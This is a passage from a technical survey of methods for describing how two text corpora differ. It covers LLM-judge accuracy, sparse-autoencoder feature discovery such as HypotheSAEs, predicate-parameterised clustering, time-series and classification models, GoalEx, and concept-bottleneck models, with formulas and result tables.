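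Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be for the Rogan–Gladen estimator to match human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for a predicate true of half the texts. By the same formula, they must be about 93% for a predicate true of one text in ten, and many interesting predicates are rarer than that. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers, none of the seven judges tested was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

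Baumann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about false positives. Among hypotheses with no real difference, about 10% tested as significant with 100 human labels alone, compared with 30% to 40% when a model supplied the remaining labels and no correction was applied. Correction methods reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. A test with only 100 human labels per corpus would also miss a real difference of 0.08 about half the time if the predicate were true of about one text in ten.

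## Finding distinguishing features first and naming them afterwards

A verifier has to judge every text separately against every candidate description, including the worthless ones. Some newer methods avoid much of this work by reversing the order. A program computes thousands of numerical features for every text, a statistical procedure selects the few that best separate A from B, and a language model then describes only those few in words. Word counting follows the same order, but these features can also detect the same meaning in different wording.

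A language model must be able to name the features. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, with similar texts having similar lists. Embeddings usually separate two corpora well, but a single number in the list tends to respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so no phrase describes it. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), the kind of network that Xu and colleagues used, converts the embedding into a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. The few nonzero entries are much easier to name.

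### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $e$ be the embedding of one text. The autoencoder encodes it as a list of feature values $z$ and then tries to rebuild the embedding from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each active feature's score by that feature's fixed list of numbers and adds the results. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimize the squared error $\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2$.

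For example, an autoencoder might have five features and $k=2$. If a text's scores are 0.1, 2.3, −0.4, 1.1 and 0.6, its feature values are 0, 2.3, 0, 1.1 and 0, and the decoder has to rebuild the whole embedding from two features. This works only if each feature captures something that recurs across many texts. A corpus may cover thousands of subjects and styles, but any one text contains only a few of them, so the features often correspond to ideas that people have words for.

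*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) trained an autoencoder using only the embeddings of news headlines, with no list of concepts and no information about which headlines attracted clicks. One feature had a high value for a headline about people who went to rescue a hurt dog and found "A Big Surprise", and a low value for one about a cable package that might be "An Elaborate Illusion". GPT-4o then named the feature "mentions being surprised or shocked".

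### HypotheSAEs

HypotheSAEs, a method from Movva and colleagues, looks for properties of a text that predict a target $y$, such as a review's star rating. If $y$ is 1 for texts in corpus A and 0 for texts in corpus B, the task is to describe how the corpora differ.

They train a small autoencoder on the corpus under study. For 114,000 excerpts from congressional speeches, it had 4,096 features, of which 32 could be active in any one excerpt. To select features, they fit a regression that predicts $y$ from all the feature values but pays a penalty for every weight it uses (the *lasso*):

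$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{loss}(y_i,\; z_i\cdot\beta) + \lambda\sum_j |\beta_j|.$$

A larger $\lambda$ forces more weights to exactly zero. The researchers adjust it until the desired number of features remains, usually 20. This step needs no language model, because one pass through the autoencoder gives all 4,096 values for a text.

GPT-4o then names each selected feature. It reads ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and writes a predicate that fits only the strong ones. It does this three times with different samples. GPT-4o-mini applies each of the three names to 200 more texts, and the researchers keep the name that best matches the feature's values. As the verifier, GPT-4o-mini then labels the held-out texts.

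The method relies on a good name inheriting the feature's ability to separate A from B. Movva and colleagues prove a version of this. Let $Z$ be 1 if the feature is active in a text, and let $\hat Z$ be 1 if the predicate is true of the text. They measure a predicate by its *separation score*,

$$S(\hat Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid \hat Z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid \hat Z = 0]\,\big|.$$

For a predicate true of 30% of A and 10% of B, with corpora of equal size, 75% of the texts that fit come from A, compared with 44% of the texts that do not. The separation score is therefore 0.31, although the rate difference is 0.20. The theorem states that

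$$S(\hat Z) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1-\min(\text{recall},\ \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}.$$

Precision here is how often the feature is active when the predicate is true, and recall is how often the predicate is true when the feature is active. With a perfect name, $\delta$ is 0 and the description has the same separation score as the feature. The guarantee weakens quickly as names become less accurate. If precision and recall are both 0.8 and the feature is inactive in 95% of texts, $\delta$ is 0.21, so a feature with a separation score of 0.31 guarantees only that its description scores at least 0.10.

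An experiment on restaurant reviews gives better evidence that names matter. GPT-4o wrote ten names for each of 20 features, and Movva and colleagues compared the best-matching name with the worst. The 20 best names together explained 76% of the variance in star ratings, and the 20 worst explained 61%. For one feature, the best name was about disputes over billing or refunds and explained 10% of the variance by itself. The worst was about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a problem and explained almost none.

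### Results against other methods

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups texts into topics by their embeddings, and a language model then names the topics. NLParam comes from *Explaining Datasets in Words*, by Zhong and colleagues. HypoGeniC has a language model propose descriptions from labelled examples and revise them based on its errors.

In the tests with known answers, the positive texts were Wikipedia articles or congressional bills on any of five or fifteen chosen topics, and each method had to recover those topics. The F1 score measures how closely the texts that fit a description match the texts in the topic. For the real data, each method produced 20 descriptions for each of three datasets: headlines, restaurant reviews and congressional speeches.

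| Method | F1, Wikipedia, 5 topics | F1, Wikipedia, 15 topics | F1, bills, 5 topics | Significant descriptions out of 60 | Time and cost, speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 45 | 18 minutes, $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 23 | 3 minutes, $0.19 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 24 | 15 hours, $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 20 | 10 hours, $11.02 |

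HypotheSAEs beats BERTopic by an average of 0.06 in F1, but by only 0.02 on the bills. GPT-4o also judged BERTopic's descriptions of the bills closer in meaning to the true topics than those from HypotheSAEs. So when the differences are all topics, a topic model that is much cheaper to run does nearly as well. The gap is larger for headlines, which often differ in tone or framing. There, 15 of the 20 descriptions from HypotheSAEs were significant, but only one from BERTopic was.

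The cost advantage over the other two methods is even greater than the table shows, because those methods used only 20,000 of the speech excerpts. They were limited to this subset because they have a language model label every training text.

Some of the 45 significant descriptions repeat the same finding. Movva and colleagues count a description as significant if it still helps to predict the target when the other 19 are in the same regression. This is meant to penalise repetition, but with 10,000 held-out reviews, near-duplicates can pass. Five of the 15 significant descriptions of restaurant reviews, for example, are complaints about the staff. Some descriptions may also have passed because of errors by GPT-4o-mini, which supplied all the labels, although it was the verifier for every method in the comparison.

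HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, explaining 78% of the variance compared with 76%. But one of its descriptions was "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the low rating. HypotheSAEs produced more specific descriptions, such as mentions of food poisoning or dishonest business practices.

### Speeches and headlines

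The speeches come from the United States Congress of 2005 to 2007. The description with the highest separation score for Republicans was "contains the phrase 'I ask unanimous consent'", which members say to move business along. Republicans controlled both chambers in those years, and the majority party manages the schedule, so this difference probably reflects who was in charge rather than what the parties believed. Xu and colleagues designed their adjustment for procedural talk to remove differences like this.

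Two of the Democratic descriptions rank in opposite orders by separation score and by rate difference. "Mentions the U.S. national debt or raising the debt limit" has a separation score of 0.40 and an AUC of 0.51, which corresponds to a rate difference of about 2 percentage points. "Criticizes government policies or actions" has a lower separation score, 0.29, but its AUC of 0.63 corresponds to a difference of about 26 points. A speech about the debt limit is a stronger clue to the speaker's party than criticism of the government, but such speeches are rare, so criticism separates far more speeches.

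Movva and colleagues also tested whether adding the method's descriptions improves on word counts alone. An earlier study had listed 300 phrases that mark a speaker's party. Counts of those phrases predicted party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 descriptions from a longer run of HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.74. Of the 33 descriptions, 28 remained significant alongside the phrase counts. The phrase list showed that Democrats said "oil companies" more often, but not whether they were praising or criticizing them. The corresponding description was "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

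The headlines come from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. Because the headlines are paired, the researchers selected features using the difference in each feature's value between the two headlines in a pair. Headlines about surprise or embarrassing situations got more clicks, while those with questions to the reader or descriptions of help for a community got fewer. Earlier researchers had already found that negative words raise clicks and positive words lower them, so part of the gain is that the new descriptions are more specific. Five descriptions from a previous language-model study predicted the winning headline with an AUC of 0.59, and adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.70.

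Random assignment shows that one headline caused more clicks than another, but nobody varied surprise by itself. For example, headlines that mention surprise may also withhold more of the story, which could be what attracts readers.

### Reading texts through another model

Jiang and colleagues use an existing autoencoder, made by the company Goodfire, instead of training one. Their *reader model*, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each text, and the autoencoder converts the reader's internal activations into 65,536 features. The texts can come from any source, including other language models, because the reader only has to process them.

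This autoencoder gives a separate list of features for every token. To get one list per text, the researchers take each feature's highest value over all the tokens, which is called max-pooling. If $a_i(t)$ is the value of feature $i$ at token $t$, then

$$v_i(x) = \max_{t \in x} a_i(t), \qquad d_i = \Pr_{x \sim A}[v_i(x) > 0] - \Pr_{x \sim B}[v_i(x) > 0].$$

$d_i$ is a rate difference with the feature in place of the verifier. Max-pooling preserves a property that appears only briefly in a long text, but it also makes features more common in longer texts. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, independently of the others, it will appear in about 10% of texts of 100 tokens and 39% of texts of 500. So if one model just writes longer answers than another, many features will appear to distinguish them.

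Jiang and colleagues take the 200 features with the largest differences, if the difference exceeds three percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a new name for each feature from ten texts that activate it and ten that do not. The model then condenses the names into at most ten descriptions, and a judge checks each description on every text.

They first tested the features, under their existing names, on the same film-genre and tone corpora they gave GPT-5. The features averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones, compared with GPT-5's 0.90 and 0.78. The comparison favored the features because the judge could choose the closest of five names, while GPT-5 gave a single sentence. Some names were also rather indirect. For example, the top feature for answers rewritten to sound organized was named "Q/A transition points in educational content".

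Their finding that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions unusually often comes from answers to 1,000 chat prompts. According to the judge, Grok-4 did this 20 percentage points more often than the next-highest model and invited further conversation 46 points more often. One prompt described eggs being added to and removed from a carton, then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket.

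Two systems that used language models throughout found much the same about Grok-4. One described its answers as anticipating ambiguities (a difference of 18 points) and the other as ending with an invitation to continue (46 points). The features were better at detecting oddities. For example, they alone picked out corrupted characters, which appeared in GPT-OSS-120B's answers 35 points more often than in any other model's, although the corruption may come from how the researchers stored the text.

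On average, the descriptions from features had larger rate differences than those from the other two systems. More of them passed the judge's check in comparisons of one model with nine others, while pass rates were similar in comparisons of two versions of one model or two prompts. However, passing required a difference of only one percentage point, and the judge tested the descriptions on the same answers used to select the features. With 1,000 answers per model and a predicate true of 10% of them, chance alone would often produce a one-point difference, but it could not plausibly produce a difference of 20 or 46 points.

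The feature method used 3.5 million tokens for the comparisons with nine models, while the two language-model systems used 25 to 28 million. For a comparison of only two models, it used 0.7 million tokens and the other systems used 1.3 to 1.7 million. The difference grows from about twofold to eightfold with more comparisons because the researchers can reuse the feature values, while the other systems have to read the answers again each time. These counts cover only writing the descriptions. Checking a description takes the same number of tokens whichever method produced it.

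### Misnamed, split and missing features

A feature can separate A from B well and still have the wrong name. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles but has the published name "third-person singular verbs". If A contained more such titles, a reader who relied on the name would conclude that the corpora differed in grammar.

A feature's name also depends on which texts the language model reads. In their Wikipedia data, Movva and colleagues found that the texts that activate a feature most strongly can produce too narrow a name, such as "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that responds to European leaders in general. They chose a wider range of texts for the smaller datasets, but how wide the range should be is a matter of judgement.

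When a name matches a feature poorly, the feature itself may be the problem. *DECODE* (2026) explains that a feature may respond to texts that have nothing in common, in which case no accurate name exists. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) evaluates features without using their names, by testing whether a feature responds to new texts that people cannot tell apart from those that originally activated it. If it does not, the feature misses some of the texts it should detect, and its rate difference is unreliable even if its name is right.

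An autoencoder may also divide one concept among several features. In Movva and colleagues' example of restaurant reviews, an autoencoder with 16 features might have one for mentions of price, while one with 32 might have separate features for high and low prices. This can hide a real difference. Suppose that complaints about airline staff are 12 points more common in A, but six features each cover a different kind of complaint and each differs by two points. All six would fall below the three-point cut-off that Jiang and colleagues use. A general feature can also fail to activate when a more specific one activates instead, which researchers call *absorption*. Adding up related features is hard because features with similar names can activate on different texts, as *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out.

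Grouping related features can help, though. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared early and late transcripts from a model learning to play the board game Diplomacy. Three language models guessed which of two excerpts came from later in training, with and without a description. Descriptions significantly improved their guesses for 9 of 20 single features and 26 of 29 groups of features. Of 14 descriptions that a language model wrote from summaries of the games, only 3 did so. Grouping may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers first removed features that a language model had rated as uninteresting. Their user studies also found that features that looked interesting could be "worse than useless" to people, although some did help.

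This approach cannot find differences that match no feature. On the headlines, the embeddings predicted clicks with an AUC 0.08 higher than the features did, so the autoencoder had lost useful information. A larger autoencoder did not help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it. A general autoencoder like Goodfire's was trained on far more text, but mostly on conversations with chatbots. In a related test, Jiang and colleagues found that its features worked better for searching chatbot answers than biology abstracts or short stories. Goodfire had also removed many features for harmful content, so a comparison of two models might miss the difference a safety researcher most wants to find.

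*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) notes that fixing the list of features in advance prevents the possible findings from being tailored to quirks of A and B, because the features come from the autoencoder's earlier training on other texts. The selection still needs a correction for multiple tests. Without one, a 5% threshold would pass about 3,300 of 65,536 features even if both corpora came from the same source.

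### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in several other uses. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) responds to two large evaluations from 2025. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Those that used autoencoder features did no better than those that used the language model's activations directly. In the other, Wu and colleagues tested autoencoders on 500 concepts. Simple methods were better at detecting a concept in a text, and prompting and fine-tuning were better at making a model write about one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave autoencoders lower priority.

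Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect or use it. An autoencoder is at a disadvantage in such tasks because its features reconstruct the activations imperfectly and cannot contain more information than the activations do. In corpus comparison, the researcher does not know which concept to look for, so a classifier trained to detect a known one, such as basketball players, is no help. An autoencoder supplies thousands of candidate concepts, and a simple calculation finds the relevant ones.

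They add that an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery. Once it has suggested a description, a verifier can check the description directly on the texts, without using the feature's values. This protects against false findings, but real differences can still be missed. If a feature responds to only a third of the complaints about legroom, its rate difference may be too small for the feature to be selected, and the verifier will never receive the description.

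The argument also omits the main competitor, the proposer, which can list unknown concepts, unlike classifiers and steering methods. HypotheSAEs clearly beat the language-model methods of 2024, but the evidence against newer models is mixed. GPT-5 did better than HypotheSAEs on film genres and about equally well on tones, and Kempf and colleagues found an autoencoder method and a language-model method roughly equal overall. The case for features is strongest for large collections that researchers compare repeatedly, and for rare or odd patterns that a model misses when it reads a thousand texts at once.

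## Statistical models whose parameters are natural-language predicates

A list of true descriptions can still be repetitive. Suppose that "mentions rude staff" and "complains about the cabin crew" are true of exactly the same reviews, 30% of A and 10% of B, while "mentions lack of legroom" is true of 25% of A and 10% of B. Ranking by rate difference puts legroom third. But for someone who wants only two descriptions, rude staff and legroom are a better pair than the top two, because the cabin crew description adds no information for telling A from B once rude staff is included.

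A regression on all three predicates would detect the overlap. Zhong's *Augmenting statistical models with natural language* divides such an analysis into three steps: thinking of features, checking every item for each feature, and fitting the weights. Traditional statistics covers only the third step, so people have to do the first two. *Explaining Datasets in Words*, by Zhong and colleagues, automates all three by making the predicates parameters of the model, so the fitting procedure chooses both their wording and their weights. HypotheSAEs also selects its features jointly, using a lasso, but does so before describing them in words.

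### Predicate-conditioned distributions

The models share one component, the *predicate-conditioned distribution*. It gives each text in a collection a probability that depends on which predicates are true of it. Let $\phi(x)$ be a list of $K$ zeros and ones for the text $x$, with a 1 for each predicate that is true, and let $w$ be a list of $K$ weights. Then

$$p(x) \propto e^{\,w\cdot\phi(x)}.$$

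Zhong and colleagues give the example of "is in English" with a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" with a weight of 3. In a collection of four texts, one of each combination, the probabilities are:

| Text | $w\cdot\phi(x)$ | $e^{w\cdot\phi(x)}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| not English, sport | 3 | 20.09 | 0.946 |
| not English, not sport | 0 | 1 | 0.047 |
| English, sport | −2 | 0.135 | 0.006 |
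| English, not sport | −5 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |

If the predicate "is about sport" has a weight of 3, a text about sport is $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as one that differs only in not being about sport. The verifier gives each text a one for every predicate that is true of it and a zero for every other predicate. Two texts with the same zeros and ones always have the same probability. The distribution covers only texts already in the collection, so it can't produce new texts.

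### Clustering, time series and classification

In the clustering model, each cluster has one predicate, with a weight so large that the distribution becomes uniform over the texts that fit. Each text goes to the cluster that gives it the highest probability, which is the smallest cluster it fits. Texts that fit no predicate go to a background cluster that spreads its probability over the whole collection. If $n_x$ is the number of texts that fit the predicate of $x$'s cluster (or the size of the collection, for the background), the loss is

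$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_x \log p(x \mid \phi, w_x) = \sum_x \log n_x.$$

In a collection of 2,048 texts, a predicate true of 128 of them reduces the loss on each of those texts from $\log 2048 = 7.62$ under the background to $\log 128 = 4.85$, lowering the total loss by about 355. A predicate true of a single text lowers the total by only 7.62, and a predicate that is true of every text or exactly paraphrases one already in use does not lower it at all. The loss therefore favours predicates that are specific, reasonably common and different from one another, without a separate rule for any of these.

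The time-series model takes texts $x_1, \dots, x_T$ in order of date and lets the weights drift:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{t \ge 2} \lVert w_t - w_{t-1}\rVert^2 - \sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid \phi, w_t).$$

The first term penalises sudden changes in the weights, which could otherwise jump to fit every text. The second rewards weights that fit the text at each moment. A larger $\lambda$ gives smoother trends.

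The classification model is the one for a corpus pair, with A and B as its two classes. It is a logistic regression on the zeros and ones. With a table of weights $W$ that has one row per class, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \frac{e^{(W\phi(x_i))_{y_i}}}{\sum_c e^{(W\phi(x_i))_c}},$$

where $y_i$ is the class of text $x_i$. For a single predicate true of 30% of A and 10% of B, and with a constant term added, the fitted weight for A over B is the log-odds ratio, $\log(0.27/0.07)$ or 1.35. With several predicates, a weight depends on what else is in the model, as in a word-count classifier. A predicate that is more common in A can even end up with a negative weight, so a description of A and B should give the two rates as well.

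### Fitting the words

Gradient descent can adjust the weights but not the wording of a predicate. Zhong and colleagues get around this by searching over directions in an embedding space and turning the directions into words:

1. *Relax.* Replace the 0 or 1 for each predicate with the dot product $\tilde\phi_k \cdot e_x$, where $e_x$ is the text's embedding, scaled to length 1, and $\tilde\phi_k$ is a direction of the same length. Each direction starts as the embedding of a random text.
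2. *Optimise.* The loss now changes smoothly with the directions, so gradient descent can improve them. The procedure alternates between directions and weights for ten rounds.
3. *Put into words.* Sort a sample of texts by their dot products with a direction and show the sorted list to a language model, which proposes predicates that explain why some texts come later in the list. The verifier labels the texts for each proposal. The five proposals whose labels correlate best with the dot products survive, and the first becomes the predicate.
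4. *Replace the least useful predicate.* Find the predicate whose removal would raise the loss least. Fit a new direction in its place while the other predicates stay fixed, turn it into five new candidates, and keep whichever of these and the old predicate gives the lowest loss. Repeat ten times.

The last step makes the predicates complement one another. The new direction only has to account for what the remaining predicates leave unexplained, so it is unlikely to repeat them. Because the old predicate is still a candidate, a replacement can never raise the loss.

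Like an autoencoder feature, a direction may not correspond to any phrase. This only wastes a round of replacement, because the method uses the verifier's labels to choose which predicate to keep.

### GoalEx and coverage

Wang and colleagues had already chosen descriptions jointly in 2023, though only for clustering. Their system, GoalEx, collects 30 to 50 candidate clusters from a proposer that knows the user's goal, and a verifier checks every text against every candidate. The system then selects $K$ candidates so that each text belongs to about one of them. If a text belongs to $m$ of the selected clusters, its loss is

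$$f(m) = \begin{cases} 1 & m = 0\\ 0 & m = 1\\ \lambda(m-1) & m > 1.\end{cases}$$

In a small example with five texts, the first candidate fits texts 2 and 5, the second fits text 1, the third fits texts 3 and 4, and the fourth fits texts 3 and 5. The first three candidates cover every text exactly once, so their loss is 0. Replacing the third with the fourth would leave text 4 in no cluster and put text 5 in two, for a loss of 1.5 if $\lambda$ is 0.5. With thousands of texts, integer linear programming, a standard technique for yes-or-no choices under linear constraints, finds a good set of candidates.

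This loss depends only on how many clusters cover each text. A predicate true of everything would cover every text, so GoalEx relies on its proposer to avoid vague predicates. In the 2024 model, such predicates do not increase the likelihood.

Wang and colleagues ran GoalEx on 12 realistic problems, such as sorting the errors of a summarisation system. On average, 66% of the texts fitted at least one of eight clusters, and 60% fitted exactly one. K-means assigns every text to a cluster, but the researchers argue that it may be better to leave a text out than to force it into an incoherent group. Crowdworkers who saw a text and two descriptions picked the description of the text's own cluster 80% of the time. They were right 71% of the time for K-means clusters and 56% for LDA topics, where they saw word lists instead of descriptions.

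GoalEx could also group the same texts in different ways, depending on the goal. On artificial texts that varied in topic, language and style, it recovered the languages with an F1 score of 0.97 when the goal was to group by language. K-means scored 0.25, about the same as random guessing, although its embedding model had received the same instruction. When the goal was to group by style, GoalEx scored only 0.31, or 0.45 with GPT-4 as the proposer.

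### Recovering known predicates

Zhong and colleagues tested their more general algorithm on texts with known predicates. For clustering, they took 2,048 texts from each of five collections with between 4 and 21 labelled topics. For classification, they translated newspaper articles into several languages and built 20 classes, each a combination of topic, place and language, such as English-language articles about sport in Japan. For time series, they made the same kinds of predicate rise and fall in frequency, with peaks at different times.

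The score depends on how the researchers pair the learned predicates with the reference ones. For clustering, they pair them one to one, maximising the number of texts for which both predicates in a pair are true. They then calculate an F1 score for how well each learned predicate identifies the texts of its reference predicate, and average the scores over the pairs. For the other two models, they use fewer learned predicates than reference ones, because some reference predicates are redundant. For example, if there are four languages, an article in none of the first three must be in the fourth. They then match each reference predicate with the learned predicate that fits it best, and several reference predicates can share the same match.

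Results on an encyclopedia dataset show how much the pairing rule matters. In one run, GoalEx merged animals and plants into a "biology" cluster. One-to-one pairing matched this cluster to plants, with an F1 of 0.73, and left animals with a cluster about lakes, with an F1 of 0.03. The 2024 method also merged animals and plants, under the predicate "a specific species of plant or animal". In a table that matches each reference to its best predicate, this predicate counts for both, with scores of 0.65 and 0.68. The two results are about equally informative, but the average score for animals and plants is 0.38 with one-to-one pairing and 0.67 with best-match pairing.

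The average F1 scores were:

| Method | Clustering | Time series | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Without refinement (step 4) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Without relaxation | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full algorithm | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GoalEx | 0.62 | – | – |

Plain prompting is a weak baseline because it generates predicates with GPT-3.5 until there are enough, with no verifier to choose among them. The version without relaxation is a fairer comparison, since it still tests random proposals and keeps those that lower the loss. Adding the embedding directions improves on this version by 0.05 to 0.08. The full algorithm performs only slightly better than GoalEx, and on the encyclopedia dataset GoalEx scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.68. The full algorithm's main advantage over GoalEx is that it works for all three models.

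K-means, which produces unnamed clusters, scored 0.65 on the clustering tests, so using predicates barely reduced accuracy. In the time-series tests, shuffling the texts reduced the score from 0.64 to 0.47, which confirms that the model uses their order.

The researchers also replaced the embeddings with codes that carry no information about which texts are similar. The clustering score fell to 0.50, but the classification score fell only from 0.73 to 0.72. A likely reason is that class labels already indicate which texts belong together, and the language model can find what they have in common by reading them. If so, the relaxation matters least for comparing two labelled corpora.

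The method did far worse in Movva and colleagues' comparison with HypotheSAEs, probably because a single yes-or-no label there covered several unrelated topics without distinguishing them. The 20 classes in the original benchmark provide much more information about the underlying predicates.

### Chatbot votes and user queries

In 2024, Meta's Llama-3-70B and Anthropic's Claude-3-Opus had similar ratings on Chatbot Arena. To see whether the two were equally good at everything, Zhong and colleagues fitted the classification model with three predicates to users' prompts, labelled by which model's answer the user preferred. Llama did better when the prompt "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question" and worse when it "presents a technical question" or "contains code snippets". The people who ran Chatbot Arena had reached the same conclusion by hand. Both models are now out of date, but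 the design is still useful. Because its predicates describe prompts, the result shows which kinds of prompt each model handles better, but not how their answers differ.

"Presents a technical question" and "contains code snippets" also overlap considerably, even though the algorithm fitted them together. Joint fitting removes exact duplicates, but two predicates that are true of somewhat different texts can both lower the loss. Clusters also overlapped when Zhong and colleagues sorted ChatGPT users' requests into six clusters with four subclusters each. The cluster for help with writing or editing text had a subcluster for writing dialogue between fictional characters, which overlaps with the separate cluster for screenplay writing. The cluster for requests for feedback had a subcluster for summaries, which are not a kind of feedback. They suggest asking a language model to compare the predicates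 in pairs and remove any that repeat another's meaning.

The researchers tried the time-series model on a simulated social network that promotes whatever a random user is most likely to enjoy. Liberal users gradually leave, so the network promotes more conservative posts, and more liberals leave. GPT-4o wrote the posts. In the fitted model, the predicates "expresses patriotic sentiments" and "champions specific policies" became true of more posts over time, and fewer posts asked the audience a question. The true trends were towards more conservative, more political and less engaging posts. The researchers call this an exact recovery, but that overstates the match, since patriotism is only a rough sign of conservatism.

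Fitting these models takes many verifier calls because every text must be labelled for every candidate predicate, including candidates that the algorithm later drops. Sorting 1,024 requests required labels for about 100 candidates, or some 100,000 calls. Testing 60 candidates separately on the same texts would still take about 61,000 calls. The joint regression adds almost no compute once the labels exist.

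### Choosing predicates by reconstruction

*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon et al., 2025) also selects features jointly, but uses neither labels nor embedding directions. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and lists what is distinctive about it. After removing duplicates and rare features, the researchers precede each text with the names of the features that are true of it and measure how well a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, predicts the text's words. They first choose the feature that most improves the predictions across the dataset, then repeatedly add the feature that improves them most when combined with those already chosen. A paraphrase of a chosen feature gives the small model little new information, so the procedure tends to skip it.

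On collections of 500 texts from five known categories, the chosen features matched the categories better than features from a single GPT-4o prompt did, and this advantage came only from the selection step. Fifty automatically generated features predicted which of two answers people preferred with 68.1% accuracy on one dataset and 67.9% on another, compared with 68.9% and 65.9% for 14 features written by experts.

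The method describes one collection, so to compare A with B a user would have to pool them, extract the features and then subtract each feature's rate in B from its rate in A. The selection may also favour topics over tone, because knowing that a review is about food makes many of its words easier to predict, while knowing that it is sarcastic probably helps with only a few.

### Concept-bottleneck models for text

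A *concept-bottleneck model* scores an input on a list of readable concepts, and then a simple model, usually linear, predicts the label from those scores alone. The classification model of Zhong and colleagues has this form. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) points out that systems that describe the difference between two datasets in effect learn a bottleneck with a single concept.

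Most of this research aims to make accurate predictions that people can inspect. In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) had a language model find concepts for 12 datasets and score the texts on them. The method repeatedly asks for further concepts based on the texts it predicts worst. The resulting classifiers rivalled GPT-4 prompted with a few examples and a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a smaller language model, but not a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. *ClinStructor* (2025) criticises the method as too expensive for large datasets and notes that its tests used only about 250 examples.

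Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, calculate that labelling the 560,000 texts of one dataset for 476 concepts would take 266,560,000 language-model calls. They instead score each concept by the similarity between its embedding and the text's, which takes 1.6 hours for the whole dataset. But these scores are rough. On three of four datasets, a classifier trained on Llama 3 8B's labels for only 1,000 texts was more accurate than one trained on the embedding scores for the full data.

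Sun and colleagues close the gap with a correction that uses the class labels. Their language model lists concepts for each class separately, and they set a concept's training score to zero for every text of another class. Accuracy on film-review sentences rose from 90.1% to 94.1%, close to the 94.6% of an ordinary fine-tuned model. This may be reasonable for prediction, but it would invalidate a corpus comparison. If the language model had listed "lack of legroom" under the low-cost airline, the correction would set that concept's score to zero for all of the parent airline's reviews, including those that complain about legroom. A network trained on such scores learns partly to recognise the airline, and any rate difference calculated from the scores would be too large.

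The general name for this problem is *leakage*, meaning that a concept's score carries information about the label that does not belong to the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team. Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it is hard to notice. The paper tests for it using the concepts least related to the label. If the model's scores for these concepts predict the label better than the true values do, information has leaked. Graded scores are especially prone to leakage. Feng and colleagues describe a model that scores "has a gray breast" as 0.2 for a bird with a gray head, where a person would answer no.

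Several newer systems also move away from a yes-or-no verifier. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues) uses a small language model and adds concepts until the set is complete. *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) predicts from the similarity between texts and concepts, and *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) builds concept layers into the classifier. These designs avoid many language-model calls, but users who want to report a concept as a difference between corpora would still have to check it with a verifier.

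Feng and colleagues keep concepts that a language model can answer from the text, and their search resembles step 4 of the 2024 algorithm. Each round drops one concept. A language model proposes replacements from a summary of a random half of the data, and the other half decides whether to accept one. In the simplest version, with $c$ for the current set of concepts and $c'$ for the set with the replacement, the probability of acceptance is

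$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y_{\text{other half}} \mid y_{\text{first half}},\, c')}{p(y_{\text{other half}} \mid y_{\text{first half}},\, c)}\right\}.$$

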